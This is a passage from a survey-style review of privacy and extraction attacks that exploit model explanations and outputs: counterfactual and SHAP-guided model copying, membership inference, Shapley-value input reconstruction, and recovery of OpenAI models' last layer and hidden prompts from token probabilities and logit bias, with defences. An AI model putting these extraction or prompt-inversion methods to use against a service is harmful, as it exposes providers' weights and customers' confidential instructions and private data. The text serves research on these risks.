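| Everything | (0.5, 0.5) | approved | (0.5, 0.4), so split at x₂ = 0.4 |
| x₂ up to 0.4 | (0.5, 0.2) | rejected | none |
| x₂ above 0.4 | (0.5, 0.7) | approved | just beyond x₁ = 0.7, so split there |
| x₂ above 0.4, x₁ up to 0.7 | (0.35, 0.7) | approved | none |
| x₂ above 0.4, x₁ above 0.7 | (0.85, 0.7) | rejected | none |

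The finished boxes cover every possible input, so the attacker knows that the copy is exact. An attacker who trains a copy on counterfactuals can't be sure of that.

Khouna and colleagues also compare their algorithm with an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to verify it, which takes at least 2n + 1 queries for n thresholds. Their algorithm can need many more if it discovers the thresholds in an unlucky order. With nine thresholds on each of two features, the worst case is 199 queries, compared with a minimum of 37 for verification. With nine on each of ten features, it is about 20 billion, compared with 181. They prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the inputs in this way has a better worst case.

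The measured query counts were far lower. For random forests of 5 to 100 trees trained on COMPAS, the attack needed about 74 to 148 queries on average. The attacks by Aïvodji et al. and Wang et al. reached 98% to 100% fidelity on the same forests, but Khouna et al. gave them a fixed 3,000 queries, so comparing 148 with 3,000 doesn't show how many fewer queries the new attack needs. The new attack did have higher fidelity when all three had made the same number of queries.

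COMPAS is an easy test for this method, and it is the only dataset on which Khouna and colleagues attacked forests. Their version has three yes-or-no features and two whole-number features, so even a forest with more than 9,000 nodes can distinguish only a limited number of cases. Khouna and colleagues attribute the low query counts to redundancy among the trees and estimate that ten times as many nodes required only about 2.4 times as many queries. That estimate may not hold for forests with many continuous features.

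For single decision trees, the new attack usually took orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-finding method of Tramèr and colleagues, which requires the service to identify the leaf each input reaches. The gap narrowed for large trees on the datasets with the most features, including Adult.

The attack requires a service that finds the closest counterfactual exactly, restricts the search to a box that the attacker chooses, and reports correctly when the box contains none. Khouna and colleagues used an integer-programming solver for this. A customer-facing service would rarely need all three abilities, although one that let applicants limit which features could change, and by how much, would come close.

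Returning approximate counterfactuals would stop this exact method, but not necessarily the attacks that train a copy. In most of Khouna and colleagues' experiments, those attacks did better with DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones. They argue that approximate counterfactuals make better training examples because they are more varied and don't all lie right at the boundary.

### Using feature scores to choose queries

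Unlike counterfactuals, feature scores don't give an attacker a second labelled example, but they can help the attacker choose what to query next. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2024) uses explanations from LIME and SHAP (a family of tools that estimate Shapley values) in this way. The attacker starts with a few known records and requests an explanation for each. The attacker then changes the features with the highest scores, three in most of the experiments, and adds the changed records to a queue of future queries. The attack limits the number of records kept from each class so that a common class doesn't fill the training set.

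For tabular data, LIME returns thresholds along with its scores. One record in a crop recommendation dataset had a humidity of 91.71, and LIME placed a threshold near 88.5, so the attacker's next query used 88.49. SHAP returns only scores, so the attacker knows that humidity mattered but not which way to move it or how far, and has to try steps such as 10 up and 10 down. LIME's thresholds, however, describe its own simple approximation of the model and may not match the model's real boundary.

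Oksuz and colleagues copied a logistic regression with 99.2% fidelity on the Breast Cancer dataset, which has 569 records and 30 features. Their attack, AUTOLYCUS, used 100 queries with SHAP explanations and started from five known records per class. They compare this with 644 to 1,485 queries for the equation-solving attack, but that range is a guess based on two other datasets. By the d + 1 rule, equation solving needs only 31 queries for a plain logistic regression with 30 features, though it also needs the probabilities, which AUTOLYCUS doesn't use.

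It is also unclear how much the SHAP scores contributed. A copy trained on the ten known records, without any queries, already did well. Oksuz and colleagues didn't run the same search with randomly chosen features, a comparison that would have measured how much extra information the scores leaked.

Harder models took more queries, and the copies were less exact. With SHAP, a copy of a decision tree trained on Adult reached 93.7% fidelity after 1,000 queries, while the path-finding attack used 18,323 queries to copy such a tree exactly. The number of features the attacker changed also mattered. In a LIME attack on a logistic regression trained on Adult, the copy never exceeded 77% fidelity when the attacker changed only the top feature, but reached 95% with 1,000 queries when the attacker changed the top five.

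The method fails on images. Oksuz and colleagues explain that individual pixels all get about the same score, so the scores don't show which one to change. Changing one pixel also rarely affects the decision. An attacker would need scores for whole regions of the image and a way to alter those regions. The gradient attacks on image classifiers avoided this problem because they matched or followed the gradients of all the pixels at once.

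### Counterfactuals for text

For a language model, a counterfactual would be a slightly edited prompt that leads to a different answer. For example, if the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, removing "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" would change its answer. Each counterfactual would again give an attacker two labelled examples, so training a copy on them would in principle work much as it does for tables. The exact methods would not work, because there are no values halfway between two words and a language model doesn't divide prompts into boxes with one threshold per feature.

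An attacker can also find some of these edits without an explanation. Removing each word of a 20-word review in turn takes 20 requests, so a counterfactual that removes one word saves at most about 20 requests. An explanation would save more requests if the prompt were longer or the edit involved several words. For open-ended answers, the service would first have to define what counts as a different answer, because many harmless edits to the prompt change the answer's wording.

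Neither the attacks described above nor the extraction studies in the *SoK* survey measure any of this. An experiment could do so by giving an attacker the same number of requests to the same language model with and without counterfactual texts, then comparing the fidelity of the two copies.

### What it costs to blur the explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest a simple defence, which is to explain only one kind of decision. A bank that provides counterfactuals only for rejected applications still helps the people who need advice, and it blocks the second step of DualCF. The protection is weak for a linear model, because the attacker still has the correct direction and can find the boundary with about ten ordinary label queries at points between the original query and the counterfactual.

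Another defence is differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any single training record can affect a result, usually achieved by adding calibrated noise. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) applied it to a neural network that generates counterfactuals. While training this generator, they limited each record's influence and added noise to the weight updates, but they did not change the classifier.

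The simulated attacker had no real data and queried the service with random values. The copy learned to match both the service's labels and its probabilities, a form of distillation. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting financial distress, ordinary counterfactuals produced copies with 83% to 87% fidelity after 50 to 200 queries. With private counterfactuals, fidelity fell to between 60% and 75%.

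Most of the protection came from making the counterfactuals useless to the attacker. With up to 1,000 queries, fidelity on the credit data ranged from 60% to 83% with private counterfactuals and from 57% to 79% without counterfactuals. On the California housing data, the ranges were 59% to 68% and 59% to 75%, so the attacker would sometimes have done better ignoring the explanations. SmoothGrad had a similar effect on the *MEGEX* attack. The classifier's ordinary answers still leak as much as before, and the formal guarantee covers individual training records, not the position of the classifier's boundary.

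Noise can even help the attacker. When Oksuz and colleagues added it to LIME's thresholds for the crop dataset, the copies improved because the queries became more varied. Stronger noise could have stopped the attack, but it produced impossible thresholds and damaged the explanations more than it damaged the copies.

Ezzeddine and colleagues report that privacy also lowered the quality of their counterfactuals, though to a level they consider acceptable. They judge quality by how far a counterfactual shifts the model's prediction, how realistic it is and how much a person would have to change. In the linear example, noise might move the counterfactual from (1.2, 1.6) to (1, 1.5), where 3x₁ + 4x₂ is only 9. The noise would mislead an attacker about the boundary, but an applicant who followed the advice would be rejected again.

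## Explanations that reveal training records and users' inputs

An attacker can use explanations to learn about people as well as to copy a model. In membership inference, the attacker already has someone's record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, confirming that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. In input reconstruction, the attacker has an explanation that a service produced for someone else and works out that person's private input, such as their income. This exposes the people the model assesses, even if their records were never in the training data.

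The experiments below all used classifiers of tables or images, not language models.

### Why training records have smaller gradients

Shokri, Strobel and Zick found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that a classifier's input gradients can differ between training records and other records. Training makes the model confident about the training records, which pushes the decision boundary away from them. Small changes to the input affect the model's probabilities strongly near the boundary but barely affect them far from it, so training records can have smaller gradients.

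The logistic regression with weights 3 and −5 shows the size of the effect. Its gradient is p(1 − p) times the weights. At p = 0.6, close to the boundary at 0.5, the gradient is (0.72, −1.2). At p = 0.99, it is about (0.03, −0.05). The attack measures how widely the entries of a gradient v are spread around their mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

The variance is 1.84 for the uncertain prediction and 0.003 for the confident one. The attacker chooses a cutoff and guesses that any record with a lower variance was in the training data. To find a good cutoff, the attacker trains a "shadow" model on similar data, knowing which records were used to train it. With three shadow models, the attack did almost as well as with the best possible cutoff.

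Half the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack succeeded on only two of the six datasets:

| Dataset | Model's accuracy on training records | Accuracy on other records | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 100% | 75% | better than chance |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98% | 52% | better than chance |
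| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 93% | 53% | ineffective |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 97% | 29% | ineffective |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 64% | 61% | no better than chance |
| Adult (census records) | 85% | 85% | no better than chance |

The Adult and Hospital models behaved almost the same on training records as on other records, so the attacker had little to detect. The CIFAR models did behave differently on the two, but large fluctuations in gradient variance from image to image hid the difference.

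Even where the attack worked, the explanation may have given the attacker no more information than the model's probabilities did. When Shokri and colleagues combined gradients with the probabilities and the model's loss, the attack performed only as well as it did using the best of the three alone. Gradients therefore matter most when a service returns a label and an explanation but withholds the probabilities.

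Attacks on SmoothGrad and LIME did no better than guessing. LIME took seconds per explanation, so the researchers tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records. With so few records, the gradient attack also failed on the Purchase dataset, so the LIME result on Purchase is weak evidence of safety.

### Measuring the distance with a counterfactual

A counterfactual gives the attacker a more direct estimate of how far a record is from the boundary. If training pushes the boundary away from training records, their counterfactuals should be farther from them. Oksuz and colleagues report that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on tabular data, with mostly weak results. In one of the better cases, on home-equity loans, the attack ranked a random training record above a random other record about 68% of the time (chance is 50%). When it wrongly flagged 1% of the other records, it correctly identified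 5.13% of the training records. Several attacks on the Adult and Diabetes datasets performed close to chance.

Oksuz and colleagues also describe an experiment on brain-wave recordings in which counterfactuals helped attackers more, raising a membership attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. The two studies used different data and procedures, so the difference in their results doesn't show which kind of counterfactual leaks more information.

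### A stronger attack on image explanations

Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. An attacker who identifies 1% of the training records with near certainty and guesses on the rest has an average accuracy close to 50%. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the share of training pictures an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other pictures. Random guessing would identify 0.1% of the training pictures.

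They tested 15 explanation methods on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of traffic signs. Their attacker trains a shadow model and collects its explanations for pictures that were and weren't in its training data. A second network learns to distinguish the two groups, and the attacker then applies it to the target model's explanations. The attacker sees only these explanations, without labels or probabilities.

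The paper reports that explanation methods with default settings leak up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work found. Individual results vary far more than you would expect from that figure. The table compares DeepLeak with the earlier attack that still worked fairly well after Liu and colleagues removed its explanations. Each cell gives the earlier attack's result, then DeepLeak's.

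| Explanation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4.1%, 10.4% | 16.3%, 6.8% | 2.1%, 6.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 3.8%, 4.9% | 16.0%, 16.4% | 1.7%, 43.5% |
| SHAP | 3.9%, 5.0% | 15.7%, 11.8% | 1.3%, 28.8% |
| LIME | 4.0%, 10.3% | 16.3%, 10.5% | 1.3%, 21.5% |

SmoothGrad and LIME had looked safe in the 2021 experiments, so an explanation that resists a simple attack may not resist a better one.

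However, DeepLeak's attacker has unusual advantages. The shadow model's training pictures came from the target model's own training set, so the attacker already knew some of the pictures in that set. When the shadow model was trained on separate pictures in the CIFAR-10 test, the result fell from 10.4% to 5.7% for SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 4.6% for LIME. The result was still higher than the earlier attack's for six of the seven explanation methods compared.

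The choice of pictures from outside the training set is harder to assess. When the shadow model's training pictures and outside pictures came from the same distribution, the attack identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of training pictures on CIFAR-10. Ben Hmida and colleagues then took the outside pictures from a different distribution, arguing that this better matches real conditions. If the target's outside pictures differed in a similar way, the attack may have partly detected that difference rather than membership in the training set.

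### Reducing the leak

Ben Hmida and colleagues also tried to make the explanations safer without retraining the classifier. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME, they searched for settings that leaked less, for example by scoring fewer, larger regions of a picture. For methods without them, they limited extreme scores, replaced weak scores with zero and added random noise.

They report that these changes cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%, but their detailed results show reductions of about 54% to 100%. Leakage from LIME on traffic signs fell from 21.5% to 0.13%, while integrated gradients still exposed 15.9% of the training pictures, down from 43.5%.

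The utility figure measures how much an explanation changes when the picture changes slightly, and counts a smaller change as better. It doesn't measure whether the explanations remained useful to people, and an explanation that was the same for every picture would be rated perfect. Adding noise to the scores could protect less in practice than in these tests, because an attacker who requests the same explanation repeatedly may be able to average the noise away.

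Differentially private training gives training records a formal guarantee of protection, which also covers any explanation computed only from the resulting model. In the *DeepLeak* experiments, this training lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 2.5% to 10%. It often reduced leakage about as much as changing the explanations did, but LIME explanations for the traffic-sign classifier still exposed 18.5% of the training pictures.

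### Explanations that contain training data

Some explanations disclose training data without any statistical attack. For example, DiCE can choose its counterfactuals from the training data to make them realistic. A rejected loan applicant could then receive another customer's record as advice.

In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) attacked seven explanation methods, including this form of DiCE, that output at least one unaltered value from the training data. All seven allowed membership inference, and four also allowed the attacker to extract training data. How well the attacks worked depended on the model and the dataset.

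Influence functions create a similar problem when a service returns the most influential training records. Random queries tend to return the same few records, often mislabelled ones that affect many predictions. Shokri and colleagues designed queries that avoid the areas where those records dominate, and recovered almost the entire training set for data with many features. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities faced a higher risk of exposure. A provider that traced a language model's answers to training documents and showed those documents to users would also reveal any that were private.

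### Recovering an input from its Shapley values

A company may remove a customer's data from an explanation report but keep the Shapley values, perhaps so that an outside firm can check the model for bias. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) show that someone who obtains such a report can often work out the removed data.

The calculation is simplest for a linear model. Replacing a feature's average value with its actual value changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are. The Shapley value, which averages this change over all orders, is therefore

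$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar x_i)$$

where w is the feature's weight, x is its value and x̄ is its average. Suppose a report gives age a score of 5, the weight is 0.5 and the average age is 40. Dividing 5 by 0.5 gives 10, so the customer is 10 years older than average, or 50.

An attacker who doesn't know the weight or the average can find both with two queries. If an invented customer aged 30 gets a score of −5 and one aged 60 gets 10, the score rises by 0.5 per year and is zero at 40. Some services use a chosen reference record instead of the average, but the same two queries work. The attack works even if the customer's record wasn't in the training data, so differentially private training doesn't prevent it.

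For more complicated models, Luo and colleagues describe two attacks. An attacker who has similar records sends them to the service and trains a small neural network to turn the resulting Shapley values back into inputs. An attacker without such records sends random inputs and reconstructs each feature separately. If the target's Shapley value for income is 0.12, for example, the attacker finds random inputs whose Shapley values for income are close to 0.12 and averages their incomes. If those incomes vary too widely, the attacker doesn't reconstruct that feature.

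Important features are usually easier to recover because changing their values changes their scores more. A feature that barely affects the model has nearly the same score whatever its value.

The researchers tested the attacks on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They trained the target models themselves, deployed them on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and ran IBM's software locally. The attacker with similar records used 100 queries and recovered features with an average error of about 10% of their range. The other attack used 100 random inputs and recovered between 28% and 95% of the features in the main tests, depending on the dataset and model. The paper reports an average error of 14% for this attack.

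Part of that accuracy comes from knowing which values are common. In a test on the Adult dataset with a neural network on Google's service, the attacker with similar records had an average error of 7.7% of a feature's range, against 19.3% for random guesses from the same distribution. Always guessing each feature's median would be a stronger baseline, but its error could not be much below half of 19.3%, or 9.7%, so the attacker still learned something useful from the Shapley values. The attacker learned almost nothing from LIME scores, with an error of 18.8%.

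In 2024, Luo and colleagues withdrew a theorem from their paper after finding an error in its proof. They had used the theorem to motivate the first attack, and removing it doesn't change the experimental results. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Toma and Kikuchi that proves that exact reconstruction is possible for linear regression when the Shapley values are exact.

### Why rounding the report may not help

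Rounding each Shapley value to one of 5, 10 or 20 levels weakened the attack that used random inputs but had little effect on the one that used similar records. Many inputs can share one rounded score, but the combination of scores in a report can still identify a single input. With 14 features and five levels, there are about 6 billion possible combinations.

Releasing fewer scores limits how many features an attacker can recover, but doesn't make the recovery less accurate. On the Adult dataset, the average error was 8.2% when the report contained only the most important fifth of the scores and 9.1% when it contained them all. The shorter report still exposes the features that mattered most to the decision.

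Leaving a sensitive feature out of the model may not protect it either. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments in which Duddu and Boutet inferred attributes such as race or sex from explanations, even when the model had never received those attributes. Other features correlated with them, and the explanation scores for those features reflected that correlation.

### Reports about language-model prompts

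Oksuz and colleagues say that privacy attacks on text and language-model explanations have been little studied. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that language models can leak private data from examples in their prompts. That risk is different from reconstructing a prompt from its explanation.

Word scores usually appear beside the words they describe, so anyone who obtains the report can read the prompt. If a provider removed the words, an attacker could not recover them with the calculation used for age, because words have no numerical scale and many could receive the same score. Prompts that follow a standard form would be easier to attack. An attacker who knew everything in a prompt except which of ten diagnoses it contained could submit the prompt once with each diagnosis and compare the resulting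 scores with those in the report.

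## Token probabilities and the last layer of OpenAI's models

The experiments on gradients, counterfactuals and private records were attacks on classifiers. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used token probabilities to recover the weights of the last layer of two large language models that OpenAI sold access to.

Token probabilities are the most detailed information that sellers of commercial language models have offered about how a model chooses its words. Customers who remove words from a prompt to see how much each one matters need these probabilities to measure each effect precisely. Developers also use them to check a model's confidence, for example by sending an answer for human review if the model gave its words a low probability.

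### Many logits from a few numbers

The last layer of a language model turns a hidden vector h, the list of numbers that the earlier layers have computed, into one logit per token:

$$z = Wh$$

W has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary and d columns, where d is the model's width. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the first Llama models had widths of 4,096 to 8,192. A list of 100,000 logits may therefore contain only a few thousand independent numbers.

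Suppose a model has five tokens and a width of two:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| D | (−2, 0) | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| E | (0, −2) | −4 | −2 | 6 |

The logits for prompt 3 are those for prompt 2 minus twice those for prompt 1. With a width of two, any three lists of logits are linearly dependent in this way, whatever the prompts. An attacker who sees only the last three columns can discover this without knowing W or h. Probabilities reveal only the differences between logits, but the attacker can subtract the average from each list to put them all on the same level. (The lists in the table already average zero.)

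To find the width of a real model, an attacker collects slightly more than d lists, puts them side by side in a matrix Q and computes its singular value decomposition:

$$Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of U are perpendicular directions. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the lists vary along each direction. For the three lists above, the singular values are about 10.2, 7.1 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the width is two. In practice, rounding errors make the values that should be zero slightly larger, so Carlini and colleagues look for the point where one singular value is many times larger than the next.

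### Recovering the layer up to a linear change

The same decomposition gives the attacker a version of W. If H holds the hidden vectors of all the prompts, then Q = WH, and multiplying both sides by V gives

$$U\Sigma = W(HV) = WG$$

The attacker knows UΣ but not the d-by-d matrix G, so the recovered layer differs from the real one by an unknown linear change. In the toy model, the attacker could use the first two lists of logits as the columns of a substitute W. The row for A would be (1, 3) instead of (1, 0), and the hidden vector for prompt 1 would be (1, 0) instead of (1, 2), but the logits would be the same.

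For a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,000, W has about 51 million numbers and G has about 1 million. The attacker therefore has most of the information in the layer but does not know any of the individual weights.

Many models allow a closer reconstruction because they normalize the hidden vector just before the last layer. This gives all hidden vectors nearly the same length, apart from a fixed adjustment, so they lie close to a sphere. W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who works out the ellipsoid's shape can undo the stretching, leaving only a rotation or reflection unknown. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker can resolve this ambiguity from outputs alone, because the earlier layers could have rotated the hidden vectors to compensate.

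Fitting the ellipsoid takes 525,825 lists of logits for a width of 1,024, while the ordinary attack takes slightly more than 1,024. Carlini and colleagues made the fitting work on Pythia-14M, a very small open model, but considered it impractical for large production models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives a similar algorithm that starts from log-probabilities. It also examines the hidden vectors of two open models, with widths of 64 and 4,096. The vectors' lengths cluster near their maximum, more tightly in the wider model, so assuming a sphere seems reasonable for large models.

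### Rebuilding logits from a restricted interface

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it offered a logit bias option, which let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens before the model picked one. By repeating a prompt with different adjustments, the researchers could observe a few tokens at a time and combine the results into a full list of logits. Their best method recovered four logits per query.

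They could also rebuild the logits without seeing any probabilities, by observing how the adjustments changed which token the model chose. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as with probabilities, and was somewhat less precise. Access to the probabilities therefore mainly saved queries, since an attacker with logit bias alone could eventually learn nearly the same thing.

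Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, describe a very similar attack that they developed at the same time. They found that OpenAI's service could return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The attack still worked, but they estimate that, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this variation raised the number of requests needed for each full list of probabilities from 25,000 to 133,000.

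Later lists take far fewer requests because the attacker already knows how the logits depend on one another. If the toy model gives A and B logits of 2 and −1 for a new prompt, the other three must be 1, −4 and 2. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each later list takes about 800 requests for a model with a width of 4,096. The attacker could also publish the results of the first stage so that others would not have to pay to repeat it.

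### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models whose true widths they knew. For five of them, with widths from 1,600 to 8,192, the estimate was exact or one too low, give or take up to two. Storing the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama model at a lower precision of 8 or 4 bits made no meaningful difference.

The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but appeared to have a width of 757. At the model's normal precision, its hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions. The other 11 became visible at higher precision, but the model barely used them. The method therefore measures the width a model uses in practice, which can be slightly smaller than its designed width.

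The researchers then attacked five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under $200 | under $2,000, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | about $800 | about $8,000, estimated |

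OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers didn't extract the last layers of the bottom three models in the table because they wanted to protect the weights. Finding only the width takes fewer queries because the attacker needs logits for slightly more than d tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

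The researchers used the real weights of ada and babbage to find the linear transformation that best matched the recovered weights to them. After this adjustment, the typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for randomly chosen weights in the tests on open models. An attacker could not run this check without the real weights, but it confirms that the method had found the right layer.

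Carlini and colleagues also worked out from the logits which kind of normalization the models used. Of two common kinds, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, only LayerNorm subtracts the average from the hidden vector, which removes one dimension of variation. After allowing for a constant that LayerNorm usually adds back, they found that one dimension was missing in both ada and babbage, which indicates that both models used LayerNorm.

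Finlayson and colleagues published a width for gpt-3.5-turbo, but it is partly a guess. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a later version of the model, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They concluded that the true width was probably 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider. About 500 of the lists would have to be faulty to explain the difference.

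The researchers guessed the model's size from its width. Most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion weights, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. This figure is one guess based on another, and the model's total could have been much larger if only some of its weights were active at a time.

### What the attacker still lacked

The attack did not extract any other layer. In a 70-billion-weight model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer contains about 820 million weights, a little over 1% of the total. Someone who had only this layer could not generate text, because it turns a hidden vector into logits, and the rest of the network has to compute that vector from the prompt.

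Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. The attack works because the last step is a single matrix multiplication. The layers before it are not linear, so the same method doesn't work on them. The 2025 follow-up work also concerns the last layer and the hidden vectors that enter it.

Those hidden vectors have another use for an attacker. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses them for language model inversion, which means reconstructing a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. The hidden prompt may, for example, contain confidential instructions that a company puts before the user's question in a chatbot built on someone else's model. Those instructions influence the hidden vector.

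The method takes the logarithms of d probability ratios,

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{ref}}} = z_i - z_{\text{ref}}$$

where *ref* is a fixed reference token. For prompt 1 in the toy model, with A as the reference, the ratios for B and C give 1 and 2. These two numbers are a linear transformation of the hidden vector (1, 2), and they contain everything that the five probabilities contain. At a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the list becomes about 24 times shorter without losing information, which gives the program that reconstructs the prompt a much more compact input. Here the probabilities put customers' instructions at risk, even though the provider's other weights remain secret.

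### Checking which model is behind the interface

Honest customers can also use the dependence between logits to detect changes to a model. In the toy model, the logit for C always equals the sum of the logits for A and B. If A, B and C later had logits of 2, 1 and 4, a customer would know that the provider had changed the last layer or substituted another model.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. One output matched the copy that had produced it but not the copies from just before and after. They suggest that customers could also distinguish between kinds of updates. If the logits change but still follow the old pattern, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. If the pattern changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model.

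The same test could catch a company that secretly sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A mismatch would not clear the company, however, because it could have retrained the model slightly to change the pattern. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes using the ellipsoid as a model's signature, which would be harder for an impostor to reproduce because fitting it takes so many outputs.

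Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm and that providers need not change their interfaces. Their argument is convincing for the width and the last layer, which a competitor can hardly use, but less so for inversion and copying. They argue that these threats already existed and only become more efficient, but they estimate an improvement of about 25-fold for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which could make the difference in whether an attack is affordable.

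### What the providers changed

Before publishing their attack, Carlini and colleagues told the services they knew were vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The paper describes these changes only as similar to the defences it proposes, so outsiders can't tell exactly what each company did. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the high cost of reconstructing logits without probabilities.

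Most of the possible defences take something from customers who were not attacking anything:

| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Removing logit bias | prevents it | less control over the wording and format of answers |
| Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens | prevents it | users can forbid tokens but not favour them |
| Refusing requests that combine logit bias and probabilities | makes it about 10 times as expensive | users can't see how an adjustment changes the probabilities |
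| Adding noise to the logits | prevents it if the noise is strong enough | less accurate probabilities and possibly worse answers |
| Adding artificial dimensions to the last layer | misleads the attacker about the width | almost none |

Researchers had used logit bias to keep answers within a required format and to imitate fine-tuning without changing the weights. Removing logit bias is the most reliable defense at the interface, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering a full list of probabilities without it. A token with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million ordinary answers, so text alone reveals almost nothing about the probabilities of most tokens in the vocabulary.

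A provider can hide a model's width by adding artificial dimensions, an unusual defence because customers would hardly notice it. The provider adds columns to W and fills the matching places in the hidden vector with random numbers small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide instead of 768. An attacker can still learn about the real columns, which remain part of the recovered matrix.

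A provider could also limit how many adjusted requests a customer may send for one prompt. The limit would have to be unrelated to the model's width, or it would reveal the width. The provider would also need to record prompts across all customers, since an attacker could divide the requests among many accounts. That record would create a privacy risk.

### Which models still return probabilities

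OpenAI's most capable models no longer return token probabilities. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, tells them to remove requests for these probabilities whenever the model's reasoning effort is set to anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they can't return probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that developers can still get probabilities from them by turning reasoning off. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which the guide doesn't cover.

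Support for earlier models is uneven. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano accepted a request for the 20 most likely tokens. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the probability of the chosen token, but only GPT-5.1 also returned several alternatives without a server error. In a later test in the thread, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These errors look more like faults than a policy, since the API has separate messages for requests that OpenAI doesn't allow.

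Google's support for token probabilities depends partly on which interface a developer uses. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked why a request for probabilities had failed. The reply was that Gemini didn't yet support them through the interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The missing feature isn't evidence of a security measure.

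The attack may not explain OpenAI's restrictions on reasoning models either. The GPT-6 guide gives no reason for them, and a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates them to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI could also have left probabilities out because it was concerned about distillation from text or because reasoning posed technical difficulties.

The developer who started that thread had been using token probabilities to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents. After moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, the developer had to remove the check and asked for another way to measure confidence. One alternative is to send the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer comes back. If the model gives a one-word answer with a probability of 90%, estimating that figure from 100 requests has a typical error of three percentage points.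 Token probabilities would have provided the figure in one request. On a reasoning model, the developer also pays for a new reasoning trace with each of the 100 requests.

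## Reasoning traces and the copying of reasoning ability

A reasoning trace contains much more of a model's work than the final answer does, and a developer can use it to teach another model to reason. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It copies some of the original model's ability but none of its weights, unlike the attack that recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models. The evidence here comes from language models, though most of the models being trained, called students, were small.

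### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

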